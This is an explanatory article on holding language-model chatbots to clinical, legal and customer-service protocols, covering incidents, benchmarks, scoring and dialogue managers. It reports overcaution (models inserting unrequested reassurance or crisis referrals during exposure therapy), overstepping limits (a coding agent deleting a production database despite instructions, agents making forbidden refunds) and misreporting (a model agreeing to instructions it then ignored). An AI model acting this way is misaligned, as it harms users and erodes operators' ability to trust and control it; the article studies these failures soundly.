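# Holding a language model to a validated protocol while keeping it useful

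## What it means to hold a language model to a protocol

A protocol is a procedure that experts, an institution or the law has approved. It sets out what someone must ask, say or do, in what order, and what they must never do. Hospitals have protocols for therapy sessions and triage, courts for the help their staff may give the public, and companies for refunds and complaints. Many of these institutions now want to use chatbots for these conversations. The chatbots would run on large language models, programs that generate text and can converse on almost any subject. But a model that converses well may not follow the protocol, and an operator who restricts the model until it does may make it unhelpful.

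Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is a clinical example. Its designers tested a version that could send only prewritten messages. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that generated new answers. In May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a long history of eating disorders, including a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The National Eating Disorders Association, the charity that offered Tessa to the public, withdrew it within a day of receiving her screenshots. Cass and the charity disputed whether the charity had agreed to the new feature.

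The Alaska Court System had a milder version of the problem while building a help-desk chatbot for probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The developers meant the chatbot to draw only on the court's own documents. When they asked it where to get legal help, it referred them to the alumni network of a law school in Alaska. Alaska has no law school, as a consultant on the project noted in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). The standard example in customer service is Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a bereaved passenger the wrong procedure for claiming a reduced fare. The passenger took the airline to a tribunal and won.

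### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A reply of a hundred words takes a hundred or more rounds of this. The usual formula for the probability of token i is

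pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can choose. A low temperature piles the probability onto the top few candidates and a high one spreads it out. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, set the temperature of their therapy chatbot to 1, because lower values made its replies too repetitive. The random draw that gives replies their variety can also turn up a reply that nobody wanted. Taking the top-scoring token every time removes the randomness but not the problem, since the top-scoring token can itself be the wrong one.

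The software places the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation in the text the model reads. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) puts the system prompt at the top of a hierarchy, above anything the user types. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted material and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. Developers train models to behave this way by raising the scores of tokens that fit the instruction, but this training still leaves the other tokens with some probability. Many operators remove the least likely tokens before the draw, but they do so based on probability alone, without checking whether a token fits the protocol.

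In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. She contrasts this with hard enforcement, such as access control. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, the database rejects the command whatever text the model produces.

Small failure rates also add up. If each reply has a 99% chance of keeping to the protocol, independently of the others, about one in ten conversations of ten replies will contain a slip (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%). The same arithmetic applies to many rules within one reply. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as word counts and forbidden words, and counted the replies that obeyed all of them. With 80 rules, no model produced a reply that obeyed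 them all. These were formatting rules with no clinical or legal content, and few protocols ask for eighty things in a single message, but a long protocol in a system prompt still contains many rules.

Asking the model whether it will comply is no use either. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with instructions on how to work on a set of 50 files. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instructions in all ten sessions but followed them in none.

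### Omissions and departures

Fidelity is the degree to which a conversation delivers what the protocol requires and avoids what it forbids. The term comes from treatment research, where clinicians use rating scales to judge whether a therapist delivered a therapy as its designers intended. A conversation can fall short through an omission, where the chatbot skips a required step or leaves it incomplete, or through a departure, where it says or does something the protocol does not allow.

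Kuhlmeier and colleagues built a therapy chatbot that delivers behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which the patient plans worthwhile activities. Its protocol has seven phases: an introduction, teaching about the treatment, finding activities, planning them, dealing with obstacles, choosing rewards, and a closing. The rules also cap each message at 30 words, require a referral to emergency services when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, and have the chatbot decline off-topic requests. The chatbot would omit part of the protocol if it went straight from planning to the closing, and would depart from it if it helped with a user's tax return.

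Court protocols put more emphasis on what is forbidden. The Alaska chatbot may explain probate procedure, identify forms and link to the court's pages. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it may not give legal advice, predict how a case will end or answer questions about other states' laws. The order of statements can matter too. A debt collector must confirm who is on the line before mentioning the debt, so a statement that the law requires after that check breaks the protocol if it comes before.

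It is useful to count departures from the protocol separately from omissions because they are detected differently. An informed reader can find a departure in the transcript, but only a reader with a checklist will notice an omission. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a voice assistant with 80 older adults and found that missing components were the main shortfall, even in otherwise coherent conversations. Kuhlmeier and colleagues make the related point that fluent therapeutic language does not prove that a session followed the protocol. The two failures also need different remedies. A filter that blocks forbidden sentences does not supply missing steps, and a chatbot that refused every request would have many omissions despite having no departures.

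A fidelity score measures delivery, and a chatbot can deliver every step of a protocol without helping the person. But when a treatment fails, outcome figures alone cannot show whether the treatment was ineffective or the chatbot delivered only part of it. Human therapists are also an imperfect standard of comparison. *The implementation and adherence to evidence-based protocols for psychotherapy for depression* cites research in which therapists left out elements of the treatment or changed it to suit their own preferences.

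### Flexibility within fidelity

A therapist who simply read the treatment manual aloud would do badly with most patients, even if a crude checklist rated the session highly. Clinical researchers address this problem with a principle that the psychologist Philip Kendall named flexibility within fidelity. The therapist identifies and keeps the core components of the treatment, the ones responsible for the change in the patient, and can adapt everything else to the person. In *Integrating cognitive behavioral therapy into music therapy methods*, for instance, a therapist may replace the usual homework with a music exercise during the session, or use metaphors from the patient's own culture, as long as the core stays in place. *Adaptation, personalization and capacity in mental health treatments* quotes similar British research guidance that a treatment's process and function need standardising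 more than the exact form of its parts.

This is close to what institutions hope to get from a language model, where the protocol fixes the steps and the model generates the wording. Viranda and colleagues designed their assistant on this principle. But whoever writes the protocol must mark which parts are core, and those parts vary. Viranda and colleagues suggest that a reminiscence session may need the details of a person's life, while memory training relies more on a standard procedure. In a legally prescribed disclosure, the wording itself may be core.

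Some evidence also suggests that models do not separate the two very well. When Kuhlmeier and colleagues gave their chatbot more conversational freedom in early tests, it followed the protocol less closely and its replies became inconsistent, so they went back to taking it through the seven phases in a fixed order. This was informal testing on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

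### What counts as useful

Usefulness needs a definition as much as fidelity does, or any loss of it will be easy to overlook. Four measures recur in the research. The most direct is whether the conversation solves the person's problem, such as whether the passenger gets the right fare or the heir finds the right form. Another is the number of turns the conversation takes, where a turn is one message from one party. Sessions with the older adults' voice assistant averaged 19.4 turns and six minutes. Fewer turns usually means less effort for the user, but a session can also be short because the chatbot skipped half of the protocol.

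People's ratings of the exchange also pick up things that no protocol mentions. Early testers of the Alaska chatbot disliked its condolences because everyone else in their lives was already offering them, so the team took most of the sympathy out. But ratings are poor evidence of fidelity. The older adults rated their assistant favourably while it was leaving out required components, and they had no way of knowing what it should have included.

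The last measure is whether the system appropriately handles requests that the protocol does not cover. It does not have to answer them. For example, a probate chatbot asked about divorce does well if it declines and links to the right page.

Controlling a model can make it much less useful on these measures. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both text and images, and found that adding a system message lowered every model's accuracy on its underlying task. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models, fell from 83.1 to 52.4.

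### Scripted and generative chatbots

Before language models, developers kept a chatbot faithful to a protocol by writing everything it could say in advance. In a typical scripted chatbot, software sorts each user message into one of a fixed set of categories, and a hand-written flow supplies the next message. Reviewers can read every path before anyone uses the chatbot. Woebot Health, the maker of a well-known therapy chatbot of this kind, said that its writers wrote every line and its clinicians reviewed them. A Scientific American reporter who tried Woebot and a similar product, Wysa, found that such chatbots could not go far wrong, but that the conversations felt prescriptive and flat.

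A more serious complaint than flatness is that scripts break when people write something the author did not expect. Tessa, in its original scripted form, is the best-documented case. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that unanticipated replies were the most common source of trouble. When Tessa asked users to name a few things that made them feel good about themselves, one wrote that they hated their appearance, their family did not like them, and they had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!", a line that no reviewer would have objected to when reading the script alone.

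The team was able to repair this by replacing most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and using software that detected the tone of a message to choose between replies. They found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments they reviewed after March 10, 2020. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours over six months. But Tessa led its users through eight conversations on fixed topics. A help desk that takes any question needs written replies to far more unexpected messages, and Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) add in *Following the Flow the Law Requires* that every new client and every revised procedure means writing and testing another flow.

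A language model that generates its replies freely can respond sensibly to the user who hates their appearance, even if nobody planned for that user. But nobody can read its replies in advance, and Tessa, which had once been too cheerful, ended up giving out calorie targets. A script can also be unsafe if it isn't reviewed well. In October 2022, months before the calorie advice, Tessa was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The head of Cass says this text was prewritten, and the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's design denies that her team wrote it.

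### Who answers for a departure

The Air Canada passenger was Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot led Moffatt to believe that a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site where the policy excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the week, but Air Canada refused the claim.

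In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website and that the company is responsible for all the information there. The chatbot's link to another page of the site did not excuse the airline, since a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay CA$650.88 in damages, for a total of CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

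This was a small claim in British Columbia, and it does not bind other courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on preprogrammed tools. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, and the reasoning does not depend on the type. The airline was found negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An operator that could document serious controls would presumably have a stronger defense, though the case did not test that. Alaska's courts warn users that their chatbot makes mistakes and ask them to check each answer against the linked pages. It is also unclear whether such a warning would have protected Air Canada from liability.

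For an operator who wants more than a warning, there are five points at which to apply control:

- the prompt, where the operator writes out the protocol as instructions;
- the choice of step, which a dialogue manager, a program outside the model, can make by recording where the conversation stands and deciding what comes next;
- the source material, which the operator can narrow to reviewed documents, with a search program handing the model the best matches to answer from;
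- the permitted words, which can come from a list of approved sentences or from constrained decoding, a method that blocks any token that would break a formal rule;
- the finished reply or action, which a verifier, a separate program or model, can check against the protocol before it takes effect.

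## Protocols written into the prompt, and how adherence is scored

The simplest way to hold a model to a protocol is to write the whole procedure into the system prompt. For a refund desk, the prompt might list the steps in order, the conditions for a refund, the promises the chatbot must never make, and when to hand the customer over to a person. No other software keeps track of the conversation, so the model must work out each next step from the procedure and everything said so far.

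A manager or clinician can write such a prompt in ordinary language and change a rule by editing a sentence. But a prompt only makes the right reply more likely, and how much more likely depends partly on how precisely it states the rules. Adherence is also hard to measure, because the people and programs that score conversations often disagree about whether the chatbot followed the rules.

### Loose and exact prompts

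People on hemodialysis, where a machine filters the blood in place of the kidneys, often develop anemia. Doctors treat it with intravenous iron and drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, adjusting both according to blood tests. In *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025) wrote one institution's anemia protocol into a GPT-based system and tested it on 600 simulated cases. Each case consisted of six values, including the patient's hemoglobin, its rate of change and the current drug dose. About a third of the cases deliberately included conflicting or extreme results. Two kidney specialists compared each recommendation with the protocol and accepted only exact matches.

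With a loosely worded prompt, 96 of 300 recommendations matched (32%). The most common error was a wrong change in the drug dose. In several cases the model made dangerous errors, advising patients to continue the drug at hemoglobin levels above 12.5 g/dL, where the protocol requires a stop, or to take iron when they already had far too much. The team then rewrote the prompt with explicit thresholds, doses and waiting times. For a patient with low iron and a slowly falling hemoglobin of 8.7 g/dL, the new rules prescribe a dose increase of exactly 10 micrograms and five iron treatments of 200 mg. All 300 cases tested with this version matched.

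This jump is weaker evidence about prompts than it seems, because the team changed much more than the wording. The second version ran at temperature 0 and gave no recommendation unless all six values were present and plausible. It filled in a fixed template from a short list of permitted recommendations, and anything else triggered a request for a doctor's review. The first prompt seems to have lacked some of the rules, since the paper lists the full iron algorithm and the waiting times among the additions. Part of the 32% may therefore reflect a model guessing at one institution's dosing steps. A perfect score on 300 cases also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a system that fails in 1% of cases would complete 300 independent cases without an error about 5% of the time.

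Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues accept that an ordinary rule-based program could apply the same dosing rules. They keep the language model because it can explain a recommendation and ask for missing data in plain language. When a protocol is just a table of thresholds, letting the rule-based program choose the dose and the model explain it would probably be safer. Most conversations can't be written as a table, though, and these simulated cases were single decisions with no conversation.

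### Tests with simulated customers

Most of the evidence on whole conversations comes from customer service, and much of it from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test that the software company Sierra launched in June 2024. It tests agents, which are models that can act through tool calls, or structured requests to run an outside function such as cancelling a booking. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) describes how such tests work. Each domain, such as an airline or a shop, has a written policy, a set of tools and a database of customers and orders. Each task adds a customer with a request, a starting state for the database, and the behaviour expected of the agent. A second language model plays the customer, who may well ask for something the policy forbids. At the end, software compares the database with the state it should be in. If the agent should have refused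 the request, it passes by leaving the database unchanged.

The airline tasks are a fairly pure test of prompt-only control. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) points out that the airline's tools do not check whether a passenger qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so only the model can prevent a forbidden refund.

Sierra has extended the test twice. In June 2025, τ²-bench added tasks in which the agent has to guide a customer who also takes some of the actions. In March 2026, τ³-Bench added a voice version and a banking domain, where the policies and product details fill 698 documents. Sierra reports that an average banking task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

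Scores on the older tasks are now high. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results for the airline domain, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. OpenRouter passes users' requests to companies that host models and runs the test to compare those companies, so the result is better evidence that the airline tasks have become manageable than that GPT-5.1 is the best model. The banking tasks are harder, and GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of them when Sierra released them. The best score has roughly doubled since March and is now 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max in results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind.

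Sierra also ran a version of the banking test in which it gave GPT-5.2 exactly the documents each task required, so the model did not have to search. Success rose to only 40%. In most tasks, the model had the right procedure and still did not carry it out correctly, so better search alone would not have fixed most of its failures. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

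The voice version shows how much can depend on a single required step. It uses the same 278 tasks and policies as the text version. Text agents that reason before replying solve about 85% of the tasks, and those that don't solve about 54%. Voice agents solve 26% to 38% under realistic conditions, with background noise and interruptions. Sierra traces many failures to the identity check. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it cannot find the customer's account and the rest of the task fails.

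An agent can score high on these tests without following the whole policy. Koren and colleagues had two language models estimate the share of rules in the τ³ airline policy that at least three tasks tempt the agent to break. The estimates were 31% and 46%, which would leave more than half of the rules with little or no testing. Scores can also be wrong because an agent's instructions include test examples. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results for this reason in December 2025.

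### Succeeding every time

An institution runs the same procedure thousands of times and needs it to work each time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, credit it to the original τ-bench paper by Yao and colleagues (2024). If a test has T tasks and pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t, then

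pass^k = (1/T) Σₜ pₜᵏ

Suppose two agents both average 80%. One has an 80% chance on every task, so its pass^4, the chance of succeeding on a task four times in a row, is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The other always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 0.80. Any other agent with the same average falls between these two. An operator would usually prefer the second agent because its failures are confined to certain tasks, which the operator can find in testing and send to staff. The first agent can fail on any request, including one it handled correctly the day before.

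Testers have to estimate pₜ from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimate of its chance of succeeding k times in a row is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, the estimated chance of four in a row is 15/70, or about 0.21.

Real agents tend to fall in the middle. On CAR-bench, another test for agents, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.68 on single attempts and 0.53 on succeeding three times in a row. If its chances had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 0.31, so its failures are largely concentrated in particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower on single attempts (0.67) but higher on three in a row (0.58). Which model is better depends on whether the operator cares more about the average success rate or consistency.

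Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately from success, as the average of (2pₜ − 1)² over all tasks, where pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task gets 0.36, and one that always fails the same tasks and always succeeds on the rest gets 1. An agent that fails every task every time would also get 1, so this score is useful only alongside a success rate. They combined it with other measures, such as how well an agent copes with reworded instructions, and tested 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose a good deal, but reliability improved only slightly. They left rule violations out of the combined reliability score because an average can hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

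These measures are only as good as their definition of success. If scoring is based only on the database, an agent can skip the identity check on all four attempts and still get a perfect pass^4.

### Right outcome, missing step

An agent that cancels a booking after confirming who is calling leaves the database in the same state as one that cancels it without asking. Koren and colleagues note that the expected behaviour in the τ³ airline tasks usually specifies only the final outcome. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench airline conversations by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), which found that 8% to 17% of the tool calls that changed the database broke the policy even when the final state was correct.

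Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026), in *All Required, In Order*, propose a way of scoring the conversation itself. They call it OIP-SCE, for Obligatory-Information Phase Structured Compliance Evaluation. Clinicians divide the protocol into phases, such as confirming a patient's identity or explaining the copay, which is the patient's share of a bill. They write a short description of what completes each phase and mark which phases must finish before others may start. After a conversation, the evaluator fills in one row per phase with

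- whether this conversation required the phase;
- the turn in which it started, s;
- the turn in which it first met the description, e;
- a verdict v, which is 1 if the phase was complete and 0 if not;
- the evidence in the transcript.

The conversation passes only if it meets two conditions. Coverage requires v = 1 for every required phase. OrderSafe requires eᵢ < sⱼ wherever safety depends on phase i finishing before phase j starts.

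In one example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a caller asks about a patient's copay and the agent answers $25 in turn 1. Identity doesn't come up until turn 3. The amount may be right and the identity check may succeed, so a reviewer who scored each reply separately could give full marks. But the call fails OrderSafe because the copay phase started in turn 1, and the identity phase could not have finished before turn 3. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this matches the law, since American health privacy rules make the early disclosure a violation even if the amount was correct.

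The method works well for detecting omitted steps and steps in the wrong order, but less well for detecting actions that depart from the protocol. A probate chatbot could complete every phase in sequence and also give forbidden legal advice, and the advice would violate neither condition unless someone had written the prohibition into a phase description. The verdicts also depend on a person or program reading the transcript correctly. Kulkarni and colleagues would send the ambiguous and safety-critical rows to a human reviewer.

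### How far the evaluators agree

Im tested whether automatic evaluators can tell when an agent has followed a policy. He ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version through 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, 2,160 conversations in all. With no safeguard beyond the prompt, the agents made a forbidden change to the database in 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones. Im suggests the airline rate is higher because those tasks contain many more requests that the agent should refuse. Both models are from 2025, so the rates are out of date.

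Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations for whether the agent had handled the task correctly and whether it had complied with the policy. Im compared their labels with four automatic evaluators, including a GPT-4.1-mini "judge" that read the transcript and returned pass or fail. The figures are the estimated share of conversations on which each evaluator agreed with the human labels.

| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy followed |
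|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the correct final database | 0.818 | 0.653 |
| Judge reading the transcript | 0.584 | 0.672 |
| Judge reading the transcript and the policy | 0.622 | 0.671 |
| Simple rule: did a change occur only if the task called for one? | 0.766 | 0.595 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.568 | 0.688 |

The database comparison is a reasonable guide to whether the agent handled the task. On policy compliance, no evaluator beat the baseline in the bottom row, which always answers "compliant". This is somewhat weaker evidence against the evaluators than it looks, because the margins of error overlap widely and most of the conversations did comply, so a few false alarms can cancel the advantage an evaluator gains by catching real violations. The human labels were not very reliable either. Even after meeting to align their criteria, the two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed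 only modestly beyond chance on policy compliance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.306, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also counted a conversation as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, so the labels may miss skipped steps.

The evidence of the judge's bias is stronger. The humans confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of the labelled conversations. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document, while the database comparison and the simple rule each caught all of them. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, so an operator who tested it only for consistency would have found nothing wrong.

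Without the policy, a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans considered entirely correct. Im proposes turning each clause of a policy into a separate condition that software can check against individual events, and leaving the clauses that need interpretation to a different process. This is close to what Kulkarni and colleagues do with phases. Checking clauses separately takes more work than asking a model for an overall verdict, but it would show which rule the evaluators disagree about.

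### Policies with more than one reading

Ambiguous policies cause some of the disagreement. Cao found 15 clauses in the τ²-bench airline policy and two in the retail policy that a competent employee could reasonably read in more than one way. One airline clause prohibits changes to basic economy flights and another lets any passenger change cabin, but the policy does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Another clause offers compensation for delays "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. Agents usually took this to mean that the passenger had to change or cancel first, but the test required them to pay without this. On one such task, all 12 attempts by three models failed.

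Ambiguous clauses affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. The models averaged 37% on these and 51% on the others. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap, scoring 32.1% on the affected tasks and 64.5% on the rest. Cao reasonably takes this as a sign that the affected tasks are not simply harder, since difficulty should hurt the strongest model least. But seven tasks with four attempts each is a small sample. Ambiguity explains only a small part of the failures. Excluding the seven tasks raises GPT-5's overall score from 60.0% to 64.5%, so it still fails more than a third of the tasks on which Cao found no ambiguity.

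No retail task was affected, because the retail tools enforce rules that the policy leaves ambiguous. For instance, the policy is unclear about whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the software rejects the attempt however the agent interprets the policy.

Sierra revised all seven tasks in τ³-bench by changing the customers' instructions or the expected answers, and left the policy text as it was. According to Cao, two tasks that depend on the same upgrade clause now have opposite correct answers, with the workaround allowed in one and refused in the other. A single sentence in the policy would have settled both. An operator who writes a protocol into a prompt can likewise prevent conflicting readings by clarifying the text. A human employee can ask a supervisor what an unclear rule means, but a model will usually pick one reading and continue, and another model may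 pick a different one.

Cao's audit is easy to copy. The reviewer checks whether each clause covers the situation, handles the edge cases, fits with the other clauses, and relies on anything the policy doesn't state. The published anemia rules would fail the first test. They prescribe a course of iron when transferrin saturation, a measure of the iron circulating in the blood, is below 20% and ferritin, a measure of stored iron, is below 200 ng/mL, and a weekly dose when saturation is 20% to 29% and ferritin is 200 to 800 ng/mL. They give no iron dose for a patient with a saturation of 15% and a ferritin of 500 ng/mL, so anyone scoring that case for an exact match would have to supply the missing rule.

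### Safety habits that conflict with a therapy

A clear protocol can still require behavior that a model's training discourages. In prolonged exposure, for example, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient recounts the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress, which teaches them that they can bear it. A therapist who calms the patient too early reinforces the avoidance that the treatment is meant to undo. But general-purpose models learn in training to comfort people in distress and refer them to emergency services.

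*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by having them write the therapist's next reply at 250 moments in synthetic exposure therapy sessions. Three other language models scored the replies. Nearly all replies acknowledged the patient's distress, but far fewer followed the protocol. The table gives average fidelity scores, from 0 to 1, by the apparent severity of the patient's state, with the number of scenarios in brackets.

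| Model | Routine (12) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

In one scenario, a patient is reliving a car crash, frozen in the wreck with traffic coming towards them. The reference reply asks how high their distress is now, which keeps them in the memory. Qwen told the patient that they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath. Between 34% and 42% of replies from Qwen, Gemini and Sonnet contained the phrase "you are safe", which the protocol rules out at this stage. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency. It told one patient, who was recalling a hostage situation, to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

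The near-crisis scores deserve more weight than the large drop at imminent risk, which rests on six scenarios. A language model assigned the severity levels and placed the hostage memory under imminent risk, so the imminent-risk scores partly reflect how vivid a memory was. No clinician checked the scores. The three judges agreed fairly well on fidelity but poorly on whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate, where one judge's average was 0.52 and another's was 0.90. The paper also gives two different appropriateness scores for Sonnet at imminent risk, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

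BN and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible given the content of the replies, but they did not compare the same model with and without that training. The models may also have lacked enough information about exposure therapy, or failed to detect that an exposure was under way. A useful next test would be to add a sentence to the prompt forbidding reassurance during exposure and see how much of the problem disappears.

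A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing such an instruction. The models helped with 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the client learns to challenge an unhelpful thought. The system prompt told them not to mention crisis services unless the client was in imminent danger. All four did well. The researchers then added a statement of distress to the start of 29 harmless exercises, for example that the client had been having thoughts of hurting themselves. At least one judge found an inserted safety message in 31% of Sonnet's replies to these, up from 0.7%. Sonnet typically completed the exercise and ended with a check on the client's safety, while GPT-OSS-20B more often left the exercise unfinished.

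The judges counted Sonnet's safety checks against it, but it isn't clear that they should have. The behavioural activation protocol of Kuhlmeier and colleagues requires a referral in such cases, so a chatbot that carried on with the exercise would have broken that protocol. The clinicians who approve a protocol decide whether a safety check is a departure or a required step, and they need to put that decision in the prompt.

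The models also ranked differently in the two therapies. Qwen and Gemini interrupted exposure far more often than Sonnet did, but the added distress hardly affected their work on the cognitive exercises. BN and colleagues describe the ranking as the same in both therapies, but their own figures contradict this. Good performance on one therapy is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

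## Dialogue managers that decide the next step

A dialogue manager is ordinary software that picks the next step by fixed rules. The language model only interprets what the person wrote, for example by sorting a reply into yes or no, and puts the chosen step into natural language.

A dialogue manager makes some errors impossible. If the software cannot reach the refund step until the identity check has succeeded, it cannot issue the refund first, whatever tokens the model samples. But the software relies on the model's interpretation of each message, so if the model misreads a reply, the software will enforce the wrong branch of the protocol.

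### States, inputs and a transition rule

The usual form of dialogue manager is a finite-state machine, a fixed set of steps with fixed rules for moving between them. It has a set of states Q, a set of possible inputs W and a transition rule

δ: Q × W → Q

which gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. At a refund desk, for instance, δ(check identity, "details match") might be "check purchase date". A separate output rule gives the reply that goes with each state.

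*CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) defines a state machine of this kind for a Russian medical chatbot. Each transition leads from a starting state to a target state and happens only if the input meets all of the transition's conditions. If no transition applies, the machine goes to a default state, so it always has a next step.

In a chatbot, the model first assigns each message one of a few labels, such as yes, no or unclear, and the transition rule uses that label to determine the next step. Old telephone menus worked without this labelling because key presses need no interpretation.

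### A fever in the catheter chatbot

*Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of this kind at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. It is for cancer patients who live at home with a catheter, a thin tube that enters a vein in the arm and carries drugs to a large vein near the heart. They have to keep the dressing clean, flush the tube with heparin to prevent clots, and watch for infection. Two oncology nurses wrote the consultation as yes-or-no decision trees, which the developers turned into 30 small finite state machines with 130 states and 72 conditional transitions in total. Some machines have no branches. The one for a torn catheter, for example, delivers its messages in a fixed order.

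Suppose a patient writes that they have had a fever since the morning.

1. The model returns the name of the flow that best matches the message, along with a confidence score.
2. If the score is 0.8 or more, the software enters that flow. A lower score sends the message to a retrieval system, which answers from the hospital's documents.
3. The flow asks for the patient's temperature.
4. The software sorts the reply into yes or no, in this case above 38°C or not. It uses keywords for simple replies and a second call to the model for the rest.
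5. Above 38°C, the flow tells the patient to seek medical attention immediately. Another call to the model puts this message into friendlier language.

The protocol sets the 38°C threshold, and the model cannot change it. The model can still make mistakes wherever it interprets the patient's words, starting with the choice of flow. The chatbot has separate flows for swelling where the tube enters the skin, swelling of the arm, and fever after a heparin flush, and a patient with a hot, swollen arm could fit any of them. The confidence score offers little protection, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output and can give a wrong choice a high score. Lee and colleagues did not report how often the model chose the wrong flow.

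The patient may also answer with neither yes nor no, such as "I feel hot but I don't have a thermometer". If the model labels the reply unclear, the software ends the flow and passes the message to the retrieval system. The patient gets a quick answer, but the conversation leaves the protocol before anyone knows whether the case is urgent. Asking again, or treating an unknown temperature as high, would be safer.

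A third kind of failure occurs when a patient reports more than one problem. Someone might reply, "No, 37.5, but there's pus around the tube." The flow accepts only a yes, a no or an unclear reply, so it has nowhere to record a new complaint. The keyword matcher might well classify this as a no and continue. There is a flow for pus, but the patient would probably have to mention it again later.

### How nurses rated it

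Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot to find out what the state machines added. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, with further training on about 300 pairs of messages on catheter care. One version had only this training, another added retrieval, and the last added both retrieval and the state machines. Each version answered 43 questions from an earlier chatbot's collection of real patient inquiries. Three nurses with at least ten years' experience in catheter care chose the best response to each question.

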